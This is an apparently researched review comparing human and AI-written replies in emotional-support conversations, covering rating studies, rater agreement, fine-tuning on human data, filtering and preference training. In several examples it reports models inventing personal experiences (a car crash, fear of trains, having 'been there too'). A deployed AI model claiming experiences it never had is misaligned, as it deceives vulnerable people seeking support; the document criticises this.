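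One assistant cannot represent human writers in general. Gueorguieva and colleagues hired 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field, who wrote 290 replies to 101 Reddit posts. Five hundred raters scored the human and model replies, and each reply received at least four ratings. The human replies averaged 3.71, compared with 4.18 for GPT-4 Turbo, 4.14 for Llama 3.1 and 4.20 for Qwen2.5.

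The gap seems to narrow when people make more effort to be empathetic. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier study in which unpaid doctors answering medical questions on Reddit scored 1.5 points below GPT-3.5 on a five-point scale. The research assistant scored 0.68 points below the best models, and the psychology graduates were less than half a point behind. The raters, topics and models also differed between these studies, so the trend is only suggestive.

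Even the graduates worked under imperfect conditions. They earned $18 to $30 an hour and wrote 10 to 17 replies in about two hours or less, with five to twelve minutes for each. Gueorguieva and colleagues asked them to write as a close friend would, but told the models to act as peer supporters. A close friend's tone may seem presumptuous to an outsider reading a stranger's post. However, the researchers could not rule out that some freelancers used AI, which would probably have raised the human average and made the gap look smaller than it was.

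### Does length explain the gap?

Readers may take a long reply as a sign of effort, and some models write longer replies than people do. In their second study, Lee and colleagues asked for at most 150 words, but Llama 2 averaged 219 and GPT-4 averaged 186. Mistral, which had the lowest ratings, averaged 137.

Other results suggest that length is not the main cause. In the study with psychology graduates, raters preferred the models' replies even though the human replies were longer, averaging 234 words compared with 147 for Llama 3.1 and 166 for Qwen2.5. In Welivita and Pu's study, GPT-4 wrote the shortest replies of the four models and got the best ratings.

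### The template in model replies

Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the structure of the replies. They labelled each phrase with one of ten tactics, such as paraphrasing the seeker's situation, validating a feeling, giving advice or disclosing a similar experience. They then represented each reply as a sequence of letters standing for these tactics, and searched for a pattern that fit as many sequences as possible.

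The best pattern begins with an optional expression of feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". Paraphrasing and validation come next, in any order and repeated any number of times. Advice and information follow, tied back to the seeker's situation and interspersed with encouragement or a more hopeful view of the problem. This pattern matched 83% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 85% of Llama 3.1's and 90% of Qwen2.5's, compared with 40% of the human replies. In the model replies it matched, it accounted for 85–92% of the sequence.

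The researchers had developed the pattern on these replies, so they tested it on 1,000 new posts, using a language model to label the tactics. The pattern matched 69% of replies from GPT-4o, 83% from Llama 3.3 and 60% from Qwen3. They also tested the most upvoted Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post, and only 6% of those comments matched.

That last figure partly reflects people's habit of self-disclosure. The pattern has no place for it, so a comment that opens with the writer's own story cannot match. In this sample, 68% of the Reddit comments included self-disclosure. None of the models' replies to the first set of posts did, compared with 17% of the psychology graduates' replies. The pattern also leaves out questions, which appeared in at most 11% of each model's replies to those posts.

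The template could explain the higher ratings, since paraphrasing and validation are direct ways to show understanding. But the study compares groups of writers, and the models also differ from people in other ways, such as fluency. A better test would compare human replies that follow the template with human replies of similar quality that do not.

Readers who see only a few replies may also miss the template, which Gueorguieva and colleagues expect to become noticeable after several interactions. Each rater in their study scored four to eight replies to strangers' posts, but someone who confides in a chatbot every night would see the same sequence of sympathy and advice many times.

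### One reply at a time

The listeners in EmpatheticDialogues knew they would usually get another turn, so they could start with a short reply such as "Oh no, what happened?" and respond properly once the speaker had explained. Welivita and Pu's raters saw only that first reply, which favored replies that were complete in themselves over ones that invited the speaker to continue.

*HEART* (2026) comes closer to a real conversation. Its raters compared a human reply and a model's reply at the same point in a longer support conversation, without knowing which was which. Several leading models approached or exceeded the average human reply in perceived empathy and consistency. People were still better at helping the seeker see a problem differently, naming tension in the conversation and subtly adjusting their tone, particularly when the seeker was being difficult. These skills depend on the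 earlier conversation, so ratings of a first reply can hardly measure them.

### How reliable the raters are

All these comparisons depend on raters who often disagree. Welivita and Pu chose a three-point scale because raters in a pilot study agreed more on it than on a five-point scale, but their kappa was still only 0.28. Xie and colleagues also used language models to predict the human scores on a set with equal numbers of bad, okay and good replies. GPT-4o-mini matched the human score 47% of the time, or 55% after fine-tuning, compared with 33% for guessing. Xie and colleagues treat 55% as the limit for such models on this dataset. Each reply had only one rater, so inconsistent scoring probably accounts for part of that limit.

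Kumar and colleagues compared how communication experts, crowdworkers and language models rated 200 conversations, using four rating schemes with 21 questions in total. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for ratings that are close but not identical.

| Pair of judges | Median weighted kappa over 21 questions |
|---|---|
| Two experts | 0.58 |
| Experts and a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.60 |
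| Experts and crowdworkers | 0.33 |

The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the median across the individual questions is 0.33. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts was only 0.15 on whether a reply in EmpatheticDialogues showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.51 to 0.62.

Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. For 48% of the replies that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the reply validated the seeker's feelings or showed understanding. In the Reddit conversations, crowdworkers found a strong interpretation of the seeker's feelings in 50% of cases, while experts found one in 20%. Experts would therefore probably find a lower rate than the 43% that EPITOME's original crowdworkers found on Reddit.

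These problems do not cancel the models' lead. Random disagreement makes a single score unreliable but mostly averages out over thousands of ratings, and generous raters raise the scores of both human and model replies. The lead would be misleading if lay raters overvalued something models do more often, such as using standard phrases of sympathy. In Lee and colleagues' second study, model replies containing "sorry" or "really sorry" tended to get higher ratings, which is a hint of this. Having experts rate the same human and model replies blind would be a good test.

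Experts may not be the right standard, though, because a supportive reply is meant to help the person who receives it. In one of the four datasets, the support-seekers rated the replies themselves. On six of its nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with the seekers more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. Kumar and colleagues warn that seekers and crowdworkers may both tend to give high ratings. They also note that seekers in this dataset often preferred AI replies to human ones, so outside raters are not the only people who favor the models' replies.

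Recipients can misjudge empathy too, and their rating of a reply can differ from its effect on them. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested three chatbots that coached people to exercise, and some users rated the one designed to lack empathy as the most empathetic. The researchers still found that users benefited from more empathetic coaching, even if they did not prefer it.

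Language models seem to be reasonable judges of human support, since Gemini agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But all the supporters in those 200 conversations were people, so the result doesn't show whether a model would judge fairly between a human reply and one in its own style. *HEART* provides some evidence on such pairs. Human and model judges agreed on about 80% of them, as often as human judges agreed with each other. However, high agreement would not reveal whether both kinds of judge like the same template.

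### What happens when people know an AI wrote the reply

In the rating studies, nobody told the raters which replies came from a model. Rubin, Perry and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested how such information affects people's responses in nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a person or an AI. They found the replies labelled human more empathic and supportive, and felt more positive and fewer negative emotions after reading them.

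Participants also rated a supposedly human reply lower when they believed an AI had helped write it, even though nobody had suggested this to them. The results held across different reply lengths, delays and models. The effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. ScienceBlog reports that some participants would rather wait days or weeks for a human response than get an AI's immediately.

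Interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) help explain why. Almost all participants regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and most thought caring requires inner experiences that a chatbot cannot have. But they did not dismiss it altogether, and one explained that users can know it is simulated and still find it comforting.

Users generally know when they are talking to a chatbot, so a chatbot's advantage in blind ratings may shrink or disappear in actual use. This does not affect the value of human replies as training data, because users would react to the AI label whatever the chatbot had been trained on. Blind ratings are the more useful evidence for judging the text itself.

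### From higher ratings to unsuitable data

Even if the ratings are right and models write better single replies on average, many human replies are still good. One of the reviews that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite puts the average gap at 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random human reply would then beat a random model reply about 35% of the time. In Welivita and Pu's data, a random human reply has a higher rating than a random GPT-4 reply in 20% of pairs and a lower one in 38%, with the rest tied. The dataset includes 986 human replies that raters marked as good. A developer could train on those alone, although a second rater would probably reject some of them.

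The models' skill also comes partly from human writing. In the study with psychology graduates, the tactics that people used most were largely the ones that models used most, with rank correlations of at least 0.94. Developers also trained many of these models on people's preferences between replies. The rating studies therefore compare people's unaided replies with those of systems that had learned from both human text and human judgements of quality. The models' success supports training on both, and gives little reason to avoid human text.

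Some good human replies are poor training examples for a model. "I've been through this too" may comfort someone when a person writes it, but it is false when a chatbot does. If a developer fine-tuned a model on the Reddit comments without removing such statements, the model would probably learn to claim experiences it never had. Blind raters would not necessarily notice, as Mixtral's good score for its taco reply shows.

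The effect of training on human replies also depends on how good the model already is. If people already prefer a model's replies to those in the dataset, fine-tuning it to imitate the average human reply will probably lower its ratings. A weaker model could still improve. When Lee and colleagues tried about twenty models, those with fewer than 7 billion parameters often repeated phrases, gave irrelevant answers or produced no reply. For such a model, even the ordinary replies in EmpatheticDialogues would be worth learning from.

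## What training on human replies achieves

The first models trained on these collections were weak, and the human replies improved them a great deal. In later studies, raters usually preferred large general-purpose models that were only prompted over models trained on human replies, although the general-purpose models also had other advantages.

### Early gains from EmpatheticDialogues

Rashkin and colleagues tested generative models, which write a reply word by word, and retrieval models, which pick an existing reply from a large pool. Both kinds had already been trained on Reddit conversations. Crowdworkers rated the replies from 1 to 5 for showing understanding of the speaker's feelings, giving each model at least 100 ratings.

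| Model | Reddit training only | Picks from EmpatheticDialogues replies, no further training | Fine-tuned on EmpatheticDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | 2.31 | – | 3.25 |
| Retrieval | 2.82 | 3.45 | 3.76 |
| Retrieval, built on the larger model BERT | 3.06 | 3.43 | 3.71 |

The human listeners' own replies averaged 4.19. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the gains from fine-tuning are far larger than chance would produce. Extra training time doesn't explain them either, because the researchers gave the Reddit-only models slightly more training than the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning the generative model also took little computation, an hour on one processor compared with two days on 32 for pretraining.

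The retrieval models in the middle column weren't trained on EmpatheticDialogues. The researchers only replaced the pool of Reddit comments with crowdworkers' replies, which produced two thirds of the simpler model's total gain and more than half of the BERT model's. Raters found these replies more empathetic than what the same models picked from Reddit, even though listeners had written them in response to other people's stories. The human replies didn't have to be excellent to help because the Reddit comments were so poor.

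In one example, a speaker wrote that someone had come to their door with a gun. The generative model trained only on Reddit replied, "I'm not sure if you're joking or not." After fine-tuning, it replied, "Oh no! What did you do?" The new reply is still generic, but it takes the event seriously.

The best model in the study was a BERT retrieval model that also received a predicted topic label for each text. Its replies scored 4.03 for empathy against 4.19 for human replies, a difference that could be chance, but they were clearly less relevant (3.98 against 4.55). People wrote every reply the model could choose from, so its remaining weakness was mostly in choosing replies that fit what the speaker had said.

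### ESConv in live chats

Liu and colleagues started with a small version of BlenderBot, a chatbot that its developers had already trained in several conversational skills, including empathetic replies. To test their models, they had crowdworkers chat with two versions in random order and choose the one that gave better support. They compared each pair in 100 conversations.

BlenderBot fine-tuned on ESConv, with its strategy labels, beat the original BlenderBot by 73 to 20 overall, with the rest tied. It won by 75 to 20 on comforting people and by 65 to 25 on helping them identify their problems. Liu and colleagues noticed that the original did not seem to understand users' distress very well and tended to talk about itself.

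Most of this gain probably came from the conversations and a smaller part from the labels. The labelled version beat a version fine-tuned on the same conversations without labels by only 51 to 34, a marginally significant result. It also beat a version that chose strategies at random, in the same proportions as the human supporters, by 56 to 36. The model therefore has to use questions, reassurance and advice at suitable moments as well as in the right mix.

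The 73–20 result is good evidence that training on ESConv improved a small chatbot. But no human supporters took part in these tests, so the result doesn't measure how close the chatbot came to the people it imitated.

### Repetition in nine systems

Researchers later built many systems on EmpatheticDialogues, often adding information about emotions or common-sense knowledge. *A Comparative Multidimensional Analysis of Empathetic Systems* (Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2024) examined nine systems with public code, including the original by Rashkin and colleagues. It used automatic measures to compare each system's replies at 5,255 points in the test conversations with what the human listeners had written there.

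They measured specificity by how rare a reply's words are. If a word w appears in c of R samples, its score is

IDF(w) = log(R / c)

rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a reply's specificity is the average over its words. All nine systems scored below the human listeners. The researchers also used a model designed to give counselling students feedback on reflection, which means showing the client that one has understood what they said. All but one of the systems scored below the human replies, which themselves scored low. On this skill, Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers may need an approach other than imitating people.

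Human and system replies differed most in diversity. After the researchers collapsed recurring phrases, 99% of the human replies were distinct, compared with 50% of the original system's replies and less than 20% for four of the later systems. CEM, the most repetitive, gave 795 different replies to 5,255 prompts. Human listeners began their replies with 407 different words, while eight of the nine systems used between 10 and 37.

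The systems can't simply have copied this repetition from the dataset, because the listeners rarely wrote the same reply twice. The pattern fits the earlier toy case, in which favouring probable wording made generic replies more common. But repetition isn't inevitable, since two of the nine systems, MIME and EmoCause, trained on the same conversations and gave distinct replies about 90% of the time. The study didn't test which design choices made the difference.

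Raters who see one reply at a time can miss this problem, just as they can miss the template in large models' replies. Lee and colleagues point out that a program would look empathetic, relevant and fluent even if it answered every message with "I'm happy to hear that" or "I'm sorry to hear that", depending on the mood. The ratings that showed the early gains could miss the problem too. However, Lee and colleagues used only automatic measures and did not check them against people's judgements of these systems, and a reply with rarer words isn't necessarily more understanding.

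### The strategies that large models prefer

Large language models made many of these specialised systems seem outdated, but it was unclear whether they could support people well without learning from human supporters. *Can Large Language Models be Good Emotional Supporter?* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) concluded that they could not. The researchers gave models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 part of an ESConv conversation and asked them to choose one of the eight strategy labels, then write a reply.

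Kang and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the human supporter had made the same one. They combined the results into an F1 score out of 100, which takes into account both missed and mistaken uses of each strategy. They also measured each model's preference for a strategy, p, by treating each prediction as a contest between the strategy the model chose and the one the human used. The eight preferences average 1, and the preference bias is their standard deviation:

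B = √(Σ(pᵢ − 1)² / 8)

A model that favoured no strategy over the others would have a bias of 0, and one that always favoured the same strategy would have a bias of about 2.65.

ChatGPT's F1 score was 13.5, while random guessing would score about 12 given the mix of strategies in the test set. Its bias was 1.38, and asking it to revise its own replies increased the bias. GPT-4 had the highest F1 score but rarely chose strategies from the exploration stage, such as asking questions.

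Human data also helped when used to train a separate strategy planner. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model on ESConv to predict only the supporter's next strategy, then had ChatGPT write a reply using that strategy. The bias fell to 0.36 and the F1 score rose to 21.1. Three annotators compared the replies on how well they would satisfy the seeker, and preferred ChatGPT with the planner in 61% of cases and ChatGPT alone in 25%. The share of replies rated below 3 out of 5 fell from 16.7% to 8.0% with the planner, and was 3.8% when ChatGPT was told which strategy the human supporter had actually used.

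This suggests that human conversations can be a useful guide to what a supporter should do next, even when a model can already write better sentences than the supporters did. In the same figures, 83.3% of ChatGPT's replies were acceptable without any help, so the paper's conclusion that existing models "alone cannot become good emotional supporters" looks too strong.

The link between bias and quality is also weaker than the paper implies. Self-revision made ChatGPT more biased, yet annotators preferred the revised replies by 51% to 25%. The annotators may have liked other features of those replies, but the result still shows that a model can move further from the human mix of strategies and write replies that people prefer.

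### Several strategies in one turn

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Supporters often Use Multiple Strategies in a Single Turn*, argue that earlier studies misjudged large models because they set the wrong task. Those studies split up turns that used several strategies and asked a model for one message with one strategy. ESConv's makers had encouraged supporters to send several messages if they wanted to use several strategies. As a result, 2,525 of the dataset's 13,767 supporter turns (18%) use more than one, and one turn uses seven.

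The model had to answer the seeker if the seeker had sent the last message, or continue what the supporter was saying if the supporter had sent it. Prompted models were not told which they were doing. A model would also break the rules of the task if it reassured the seeker and then asked a question, although human supporters do this.

Bai and colleagues instead had models write the whole turn, using any number of strategies. Large models still used some strategies more than others, but none dominated. Their replies often included questions and suggestions, and DeepSeek-R1 used both more often than the human supporters did.

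The objection is sound, but it probably explains only part of the earlier result. Even in the full dataset, 82% of turns use a single strategy. Kang and colleagues also relied on human ratings of the replies, and those ratings didn't depend on matching the supporter's label. Bai and colleagues changed the prompt and used mostly newer models, so the new task may not fully explain the wider range of strategies.

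The disagreement has continued. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations*, still report a considerable bias in large models. Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Multiple Support Strategies within a Single Turn for Emotional Support Conversations*, hold that a turn can contain several strategies.

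### Human, trained and prompted replies side by side

Bai and colleagues also tested imitation directly. At each of 25 points in ESConv conversations, they collected six replies: the human supporter's own, three from versions of BlenderBot trained on ESConv, and two from large models given only instructions and two examples. One BlenderBot version chose a whole sequence of strategies before writing (MCC), one predicted a strategy alongside every word (MTL), and one planned each message before writing it (CP).

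Six native speakers with a background in psychology, none of them trained counsellors, rated the 150 replies on a 7-point scale. They judged fluency, identification of the seeker's needs and feelings, comforting, suggestions, and how much they liked the reply overall.

| Source of reply | Fluency | Identification | Comforting | Suggestion | Overall | Word overlap with human reply (BLEU-2) | Average length |
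|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporter | 5.24 | 4.76 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 4.42 | – | – |
| MCC, trained | 4.92 | 4.48 | 4.36 | 3.68 | 4.12 | 9.67 | 27 |
| MTL, trained | 5.70 | 5.02 | 4.66 | 3.74 | 4.44 | 10.39 | 27 |
| CP, trained | 4.74 | 4.10 | 3.72 | 3.18 | 3.80 | 5.25 | 18 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5.78 | 5.54 | 5.44 | 4.78 | 5.28 | 5.80 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 6.08 | 6.06 | 5.70 | 5.30 | 5.60 | 3.88 | 50 |

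The best of the three trained models scored 4.44 overall, compared with 4.42 for the human supporters. None of the trained models differed significantly from the humans on this question. Both prompted models scored significantly higher than the humans and all three trained models.

The paper's text goes further and states that the large models beat human supporters significantly on all five questions. Its table marks significance with letters, and two sources differ significantly only if they share no letter. By that rule, DeepSeek-R1 significantly beat the humans on every question. GPT-4o did so on identification, comforting and overall preference, but its leads in fluency and suggestions were not significant.

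The test was small. All 30 average scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each source received 50 ratings, or two per reply. With so few ratings, finding no significant difference between the trained models and the humans doesn't prove that they were equally good. The result does fit the earlier prediction that a faithful imitator performs about as well as the average person it imitates.

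Reply length is a more serious difficulty. The prompted models' replies averaged 50 tokens, about twice the length of the trained models' replies and longer than the human replies. The raters said they tended to give higher scores to replies that looked long and comprehensive. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the large models' lead.

The rating questions may have added to it. Every reply received a score for suggestions, even at points where a supporter might reasonably have asked a question and waited for the answer. This favours self-contained replies, as did the ratings of EmpatheticDialogues replies.

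### Why overlap with the human reply misleads

Because human ratings are expensive, researchers often score a model by comparing its words with those in the reference reply. BLEU-2 measures how many of the words and two-word sequences in the model's reply also occur in the reference, and lowers the score if the reply is too short. ROUGE-L, another common measure, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both.

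In the test by Bai and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest BLEU-2 score of the eight models they measured and the highest human rating on every question. A researcher who relied on BLEU-2 would have chosen MTL, which people rated 1.16 points lower than DeepSeek-R1.

One of the paper's examples shows why. A seeker with chronic pain said their hand had been trapped in a machine at work. The human supporter began "Oh, wow!", called the experience traumatic and ended with "I am so sorry". MCC also began "Oh wow" and added "I am so sorry", but then claimed to have been in a car crash and told the seeker, "I also had a lot more pain in my life than you do." DeepSeek-R1 called the injury traumatic, connected it with the seeker's chronic pain and asked how the healing had gone.

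Ignoring punctuation, MCC's reply shares 7 of its 46 two-word sequences with the human reply, mostly from the stock phrases at the start. DeepSeek-R1's reply shares 1 of its 30. The measure credits MCC for "oh wow" and "I am so sorry" but cannot penalise the invented car crash or the comparison of suffering. Lee and colleagues point out that in dialogue generally there are countless good replies, and most good replies to this seeker share few words with the one in the dataset.

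Word overlap with human replies may help compare models that write in a similar style. BLEU-2, which measures this overlap, ranks the three trained models in the same order as their overall ratings do, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. Overlap fails when one model writes like the crowdworkers and another does not, and that is the comparison needed to judge whether imitating crowdworkers is a good idea.

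In Liu and colleagues' earlier study, the version of BlenderBot with strategy labels scored slightly lower than the one without on BLEU-2, a measure of word overlap with human replies (5.35 against 5.45). People who chatted with both still preferred the version with labels.

Matching the human supporter's strategies has a similar weakness. In the test by Bai and colleagues, CP reproduced the exact sequence of strategies in 19% of turns, more than any other model, but received the lowest ratings. MTL did so in only 2% of turns and was the best of the trained models. Several sequences can suit the same moment, so the low strategy scores that Kang and colleagues reported may partly reflect reasonable choices that differed from the human supporter's.

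Supervised fine-tuning also treats the single reply in the dataset as the correct answer. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) criticise this in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*. They got better results on three models by training on preferences between replies.

### Separating the data from the model

Together, the tests suggest that training on human replies can bring a weak model closer to the level of the people who wrote them. They don't prove that human replies caused the gap between BlenderBot and DeepSeek-R1, because the large models had many more parameters, far more pretraining and extensive training in following instructions. Bai and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 on ESConv, so their test can't show whether doing so would have made those models better or worse.

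A more recent study, *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), compared 17 systems over whole conversations in Chinese. Three of its researchers also worked on the test of 25 contexts. A language model played the seekers and another scored the conversations. Large general-purpose models generally did better than specialised support systems, with both cooperative and difficult seekers. Eight experienced counsellors who played difficult seekers themselves also gave their highest ratings to Doubao, the only general-purpose model they tried. Large models therefore seem to have an advantage beyond single replies, but this comparison, like the earlier one, does not separate the effects of training data from those of model size.

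To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to test the same model before and after training. *FiSMiness* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did this with an instruction-tuned, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Interns rated replies to ESConv conversations on criteria adapted from Kang and colleagues.

| Source of reply | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before training | 2.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on ESConv | 2.9 |
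| Llama 3 70B, not fine-tuned | 3.0 |
| Human supporters in ESConv | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 3.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained to identify the emotion and strategy before replying | 3.9 |

Plain fine-tuning also helped this newer model, but only modestly. The fine-tuned model remained below the human supporters and slightly below a larger version of Llama 3 not trained on ESConv.

The last model in the table learned from the same human conversations, but in separate steps, first naming the seeker's emotion, then choosing a strategy, and then writing the reply. The interns rated its replies well above those of the human supporters it had learned from. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, gave the model a smaller lead, preferring its reply in 54% of cases and the human reply in 42%. The interns worked for the researchers who built the system, so their scores should be treated with some caution.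 Still, both comparisons suggest that a model can write better replies than the average human reply it was trained on, and that how researchers use the conversations may matter as much as the conversations themselves.

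## Experiments that filter, rewrite or replace the human replies

The cleanest way to test whether poor human replies make a model worse would be to train two copies of it on the same number of examples about the same topics, varying only the quality of the replies, and ask people which copy they prefer. Researchers have filtered human replies, rewritten them and replaced them with machine-written ones, and most of these changes raised the models' scores. But most also changed the amount of data, the range of topics or the length of the replies, so the quality of the replies may not be what raised the scores.

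### Training on 59% of EmpatheticDialogues

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient-Empathy*, had ChatGPT rate 40,250 training examples from EmpatheticDialogues, each made up of a conversation so far and the reply that came next. ChatGPT gave every example two scores from 0 to 10. "Sensibility" is how much the text focuses on feelings and personal experiences, and "rationality" is how much it focuses on logic and practical matters. With a threshold of 5, the researchers then sorted the examples by a simple rule:

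- An example with sensibility above 5 and rationality below 5 went into the sensibility set, which ended up with 23,862 examples (59%).
- An example with sensibility below 5 and rationality above 5 went into the discard set.
- Every other example went into the rationality set.

Neither score measures how good a reply is. Clumsy sympathy can score high on sensibility, and thoughtful advice can score low. Despite its name, the rationality set consists mostly of examples that score high on both scales, which the paper describes as suitable for empathetic responses. Training on the 59% alone therefore left out many replies that the researchers thought were good.

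They fine-tuned several models on the full data and on the selected sets, then measured word overlap between the models' replies and the human replies in the test conversations.

| Training data | Examples | BLEU-2, Llama 3 8B | BLEU-2, Qwen1.5 1.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40,250 | 10.40 | 6.78 |
| Sensibility set | 23,862 | 11.25 | 7.50 |
| Rationality set | At most 16,388 | 10.47 | 6.91 |

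The sensibility set beat the full data on both models and on a third, Qwen1.5 7B. It also beat the full data on Llama 3 when the researchers moved the threshold to 4 or 6, which kept 52% or 62% of the examples.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity, because Sun and colleagues don't report a model trained on 23,862 randomly chosen examples. The rationality set shares no examples with the sensibility set and is at most 41% of the data, yet a model trained on it alone did about as well as one trained on the full dataset. That could happen even if the excluded replies were good. EmpatheticDialogues may contain more examples than these models need, or a model may learn a narrower style more consistently.

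The measure is also a problem, because a higher BLEU-2 score only means that the model writes more like the crowdworkers. The paper's human evaluation tested a different model, which combined the sensibility and rationality models and was then trained further on the whole dataset. Three evaluators compared its replies with those of other systems in 200 test conversations. This model won 24.3% of comparisons with the original Llama 3 8B and lost 16.7%, with the rest tied. The evaluators did not compare the model trained on 59% of the data with the one trained on all of it.

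This filter may teach a chatbot to claim experiences it never had. In one of the paper's examples, a speaker wrote that they had been scared of getting on a train. The model trained on everything replied, "Oh no! What happened?" The sensibility model replied, "I can imagine! I have been on trains before and i was scared too!" The sensibility score rewards personal experiences, so the filter probably kept many replies in which listeners described their own.

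### Editing weak replies

Rewriting keeps the content of a human reply and tries to improve its tone. The best-known system of this kind is PARTNER, which Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) describe in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*. It takes a post from TalkLife and a reply that expresses little empathy, and edits the reply one sentence at a time, choosing a position and then writing a sentence to insert there or to replace the existing one.

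Training such an editor normally requires pairs of replies, one weak and one improved. TalkLife has none, so the researchers found replies that contained highly empathetic sentences, deleted those sentences, and trained the model to put them back. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own edits and receives a reward for each. The reward was higher if a classifier trained on the EPITOME labels scored the edited reply as more empathetic. It also depended on whether the text was fluent, the new sentence suited the rest of the reply, and the reply was specific to the seeker's post.

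In automatic and human evaluations, PARTNER's rewrites were more empathetic and more specific than those of systems built for related tasks, such as changing the style of a text. So a weak reply can still be useful for training if it is edited first. However, the study did not train a chatbot on the edited replies, because it aimed to help peer supporters write better ones. PARTNER also depends on the EPITOME classifier, which scores a reply almost as well when it isn't given the seeker's post. The reward for specificity presumably offsets some of that weakness.

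### Human replies as examples of what to avoid

Xie and colleagues used weak human replies in another way, as examples for a model to move away from. They wanted to make two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, more empathetic by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of larger ones. They started from Welivita and Pu's 2,000 rated contexts. For each of the four large models in that study, they sorted the contexts by the scores that people had given:

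- If the human reply and the model's reply both scored 3 (good), both became examples for supervised fine-tuning.
- If the human reply scored 1 or 2 and the model's scored 3, the two became a preference pair, with the model's reply as the chosen one and the human reply as the rejected one.
- All other contexts went into the test set.

The small model first learned to reproduce the good replies, including the human ones. It then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate model to score replies.

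The loss in this step depends on how far the model has moved since the step began. Call the model in training π and a frozen copy of its starting point π₀. For any reply y to a conversation x, the change in log probability is

r(y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

This is positive if the reply has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. If y⁺ is the chosen reply and y⁻ the rejected one, the loss for the pair is

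L = −log σ(β [r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. The constant β, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how far the model has to move from its starting point to achieve a given loss.

In the dropped-tacos example, y⁺ is GPT-4's apology and y⁻ is the human listener's joke. Before training, both values of r are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training makes the apology 1,000 times more likely and the joke 1,000 times less likely. Changes this large are possible because the probability of a reply is a product over dozens of words. The values of r are then 6.9 and −6.9. Their difference is 13.8, which multiplied by β gives 1.38, and the loss falls to 0.22. The loss would be the same if the apology were no more likely than before and the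 joke were a million times less likely, so the method can reduce the loss just by making the human reply less likely.

The loss doesn't encode why one reply is preferred, so a model has to infer from many pairs what the chosen replies have in common. Here, a language model wrote every chosen reply, and a person wrote every rejected one. Jokes, capital letters, typing errors and personal stories are more common in the human replies, so training probably discourages them along with coldness. Contexts in which the human reply scored higher could have balanced this, but they went into the test set.

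When the researchers combined the data from all four large models, the sorting rule produced three pairs from the taco conversation, because Gemini's and Mixtral's replies had also scored 3. The chosen reply in one pair is Mixtral's, which includes the false claim to have "been there too".

### Win rates from two automatic judges

The model-written replies in these pairs came from a simple request for an empathetic answer. Xie and colleagues made two more kinds of training data by having GPT-4o rewrite either the human replies or its own to improve them. For these rewrites, they tried a plain request for more empathy and six instructions that were more specific, including one to improve understanding, shared feeling and willingness to help all at once.

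They then measured how often a judge preferred the model's reply after training to its reply before training. The figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as judges.

| Replies that GPT-4o rewrote | Instruction | GPT-4o as judge: fine-tuning only | GPT-4o as judge: both steps | Gemini as judge: fine-tuning only | Gemini as judge: both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Plain | 56.4% | 64.8% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
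| Human | All three kinds of empathy | 73.2% | 77.6% | 96.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-4o's own | Plain | 62.4% | 73.6% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o's own | All three kinds of empathy | 76.0% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 99.2% |

With GPT-4o as the judge, preference training improved Llama under every instruction, whether GPT-4o had rewritten human replies or its own. After both steps, rewrites of GPT-4o's own replies produced better results than rewrites of human replies under six of the seven instructions. This is some of the most direct evidence that starting from human replies can hold a model back, since the rewriter and the small model were the same. GPT-4o had to preserve the original reply's meaning and intention, so a weak human reply may have limited how good the rewrite could be.

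The evidence looks weaker with Gemini as the judge. After both steps, the two kinds of data then differed by at most two percentage points, and the human starting point did better for two of the seven instructions. GPT-4o may also rate text higher when it wrote all of it.

The judges disagreed even more about how much the training had achieved. After fine-tuning alone on human replies rewritten with the plain instruction, Llama won 56.4% of comparisons according to GPT-4o and 90.0% according to Gemini. A win rate above 90% therefore depends heavily on the judge. The untrained small models were also easy to beat, since Gemini had preferred GPT-4o's replies to theirs more than 96% of the time.

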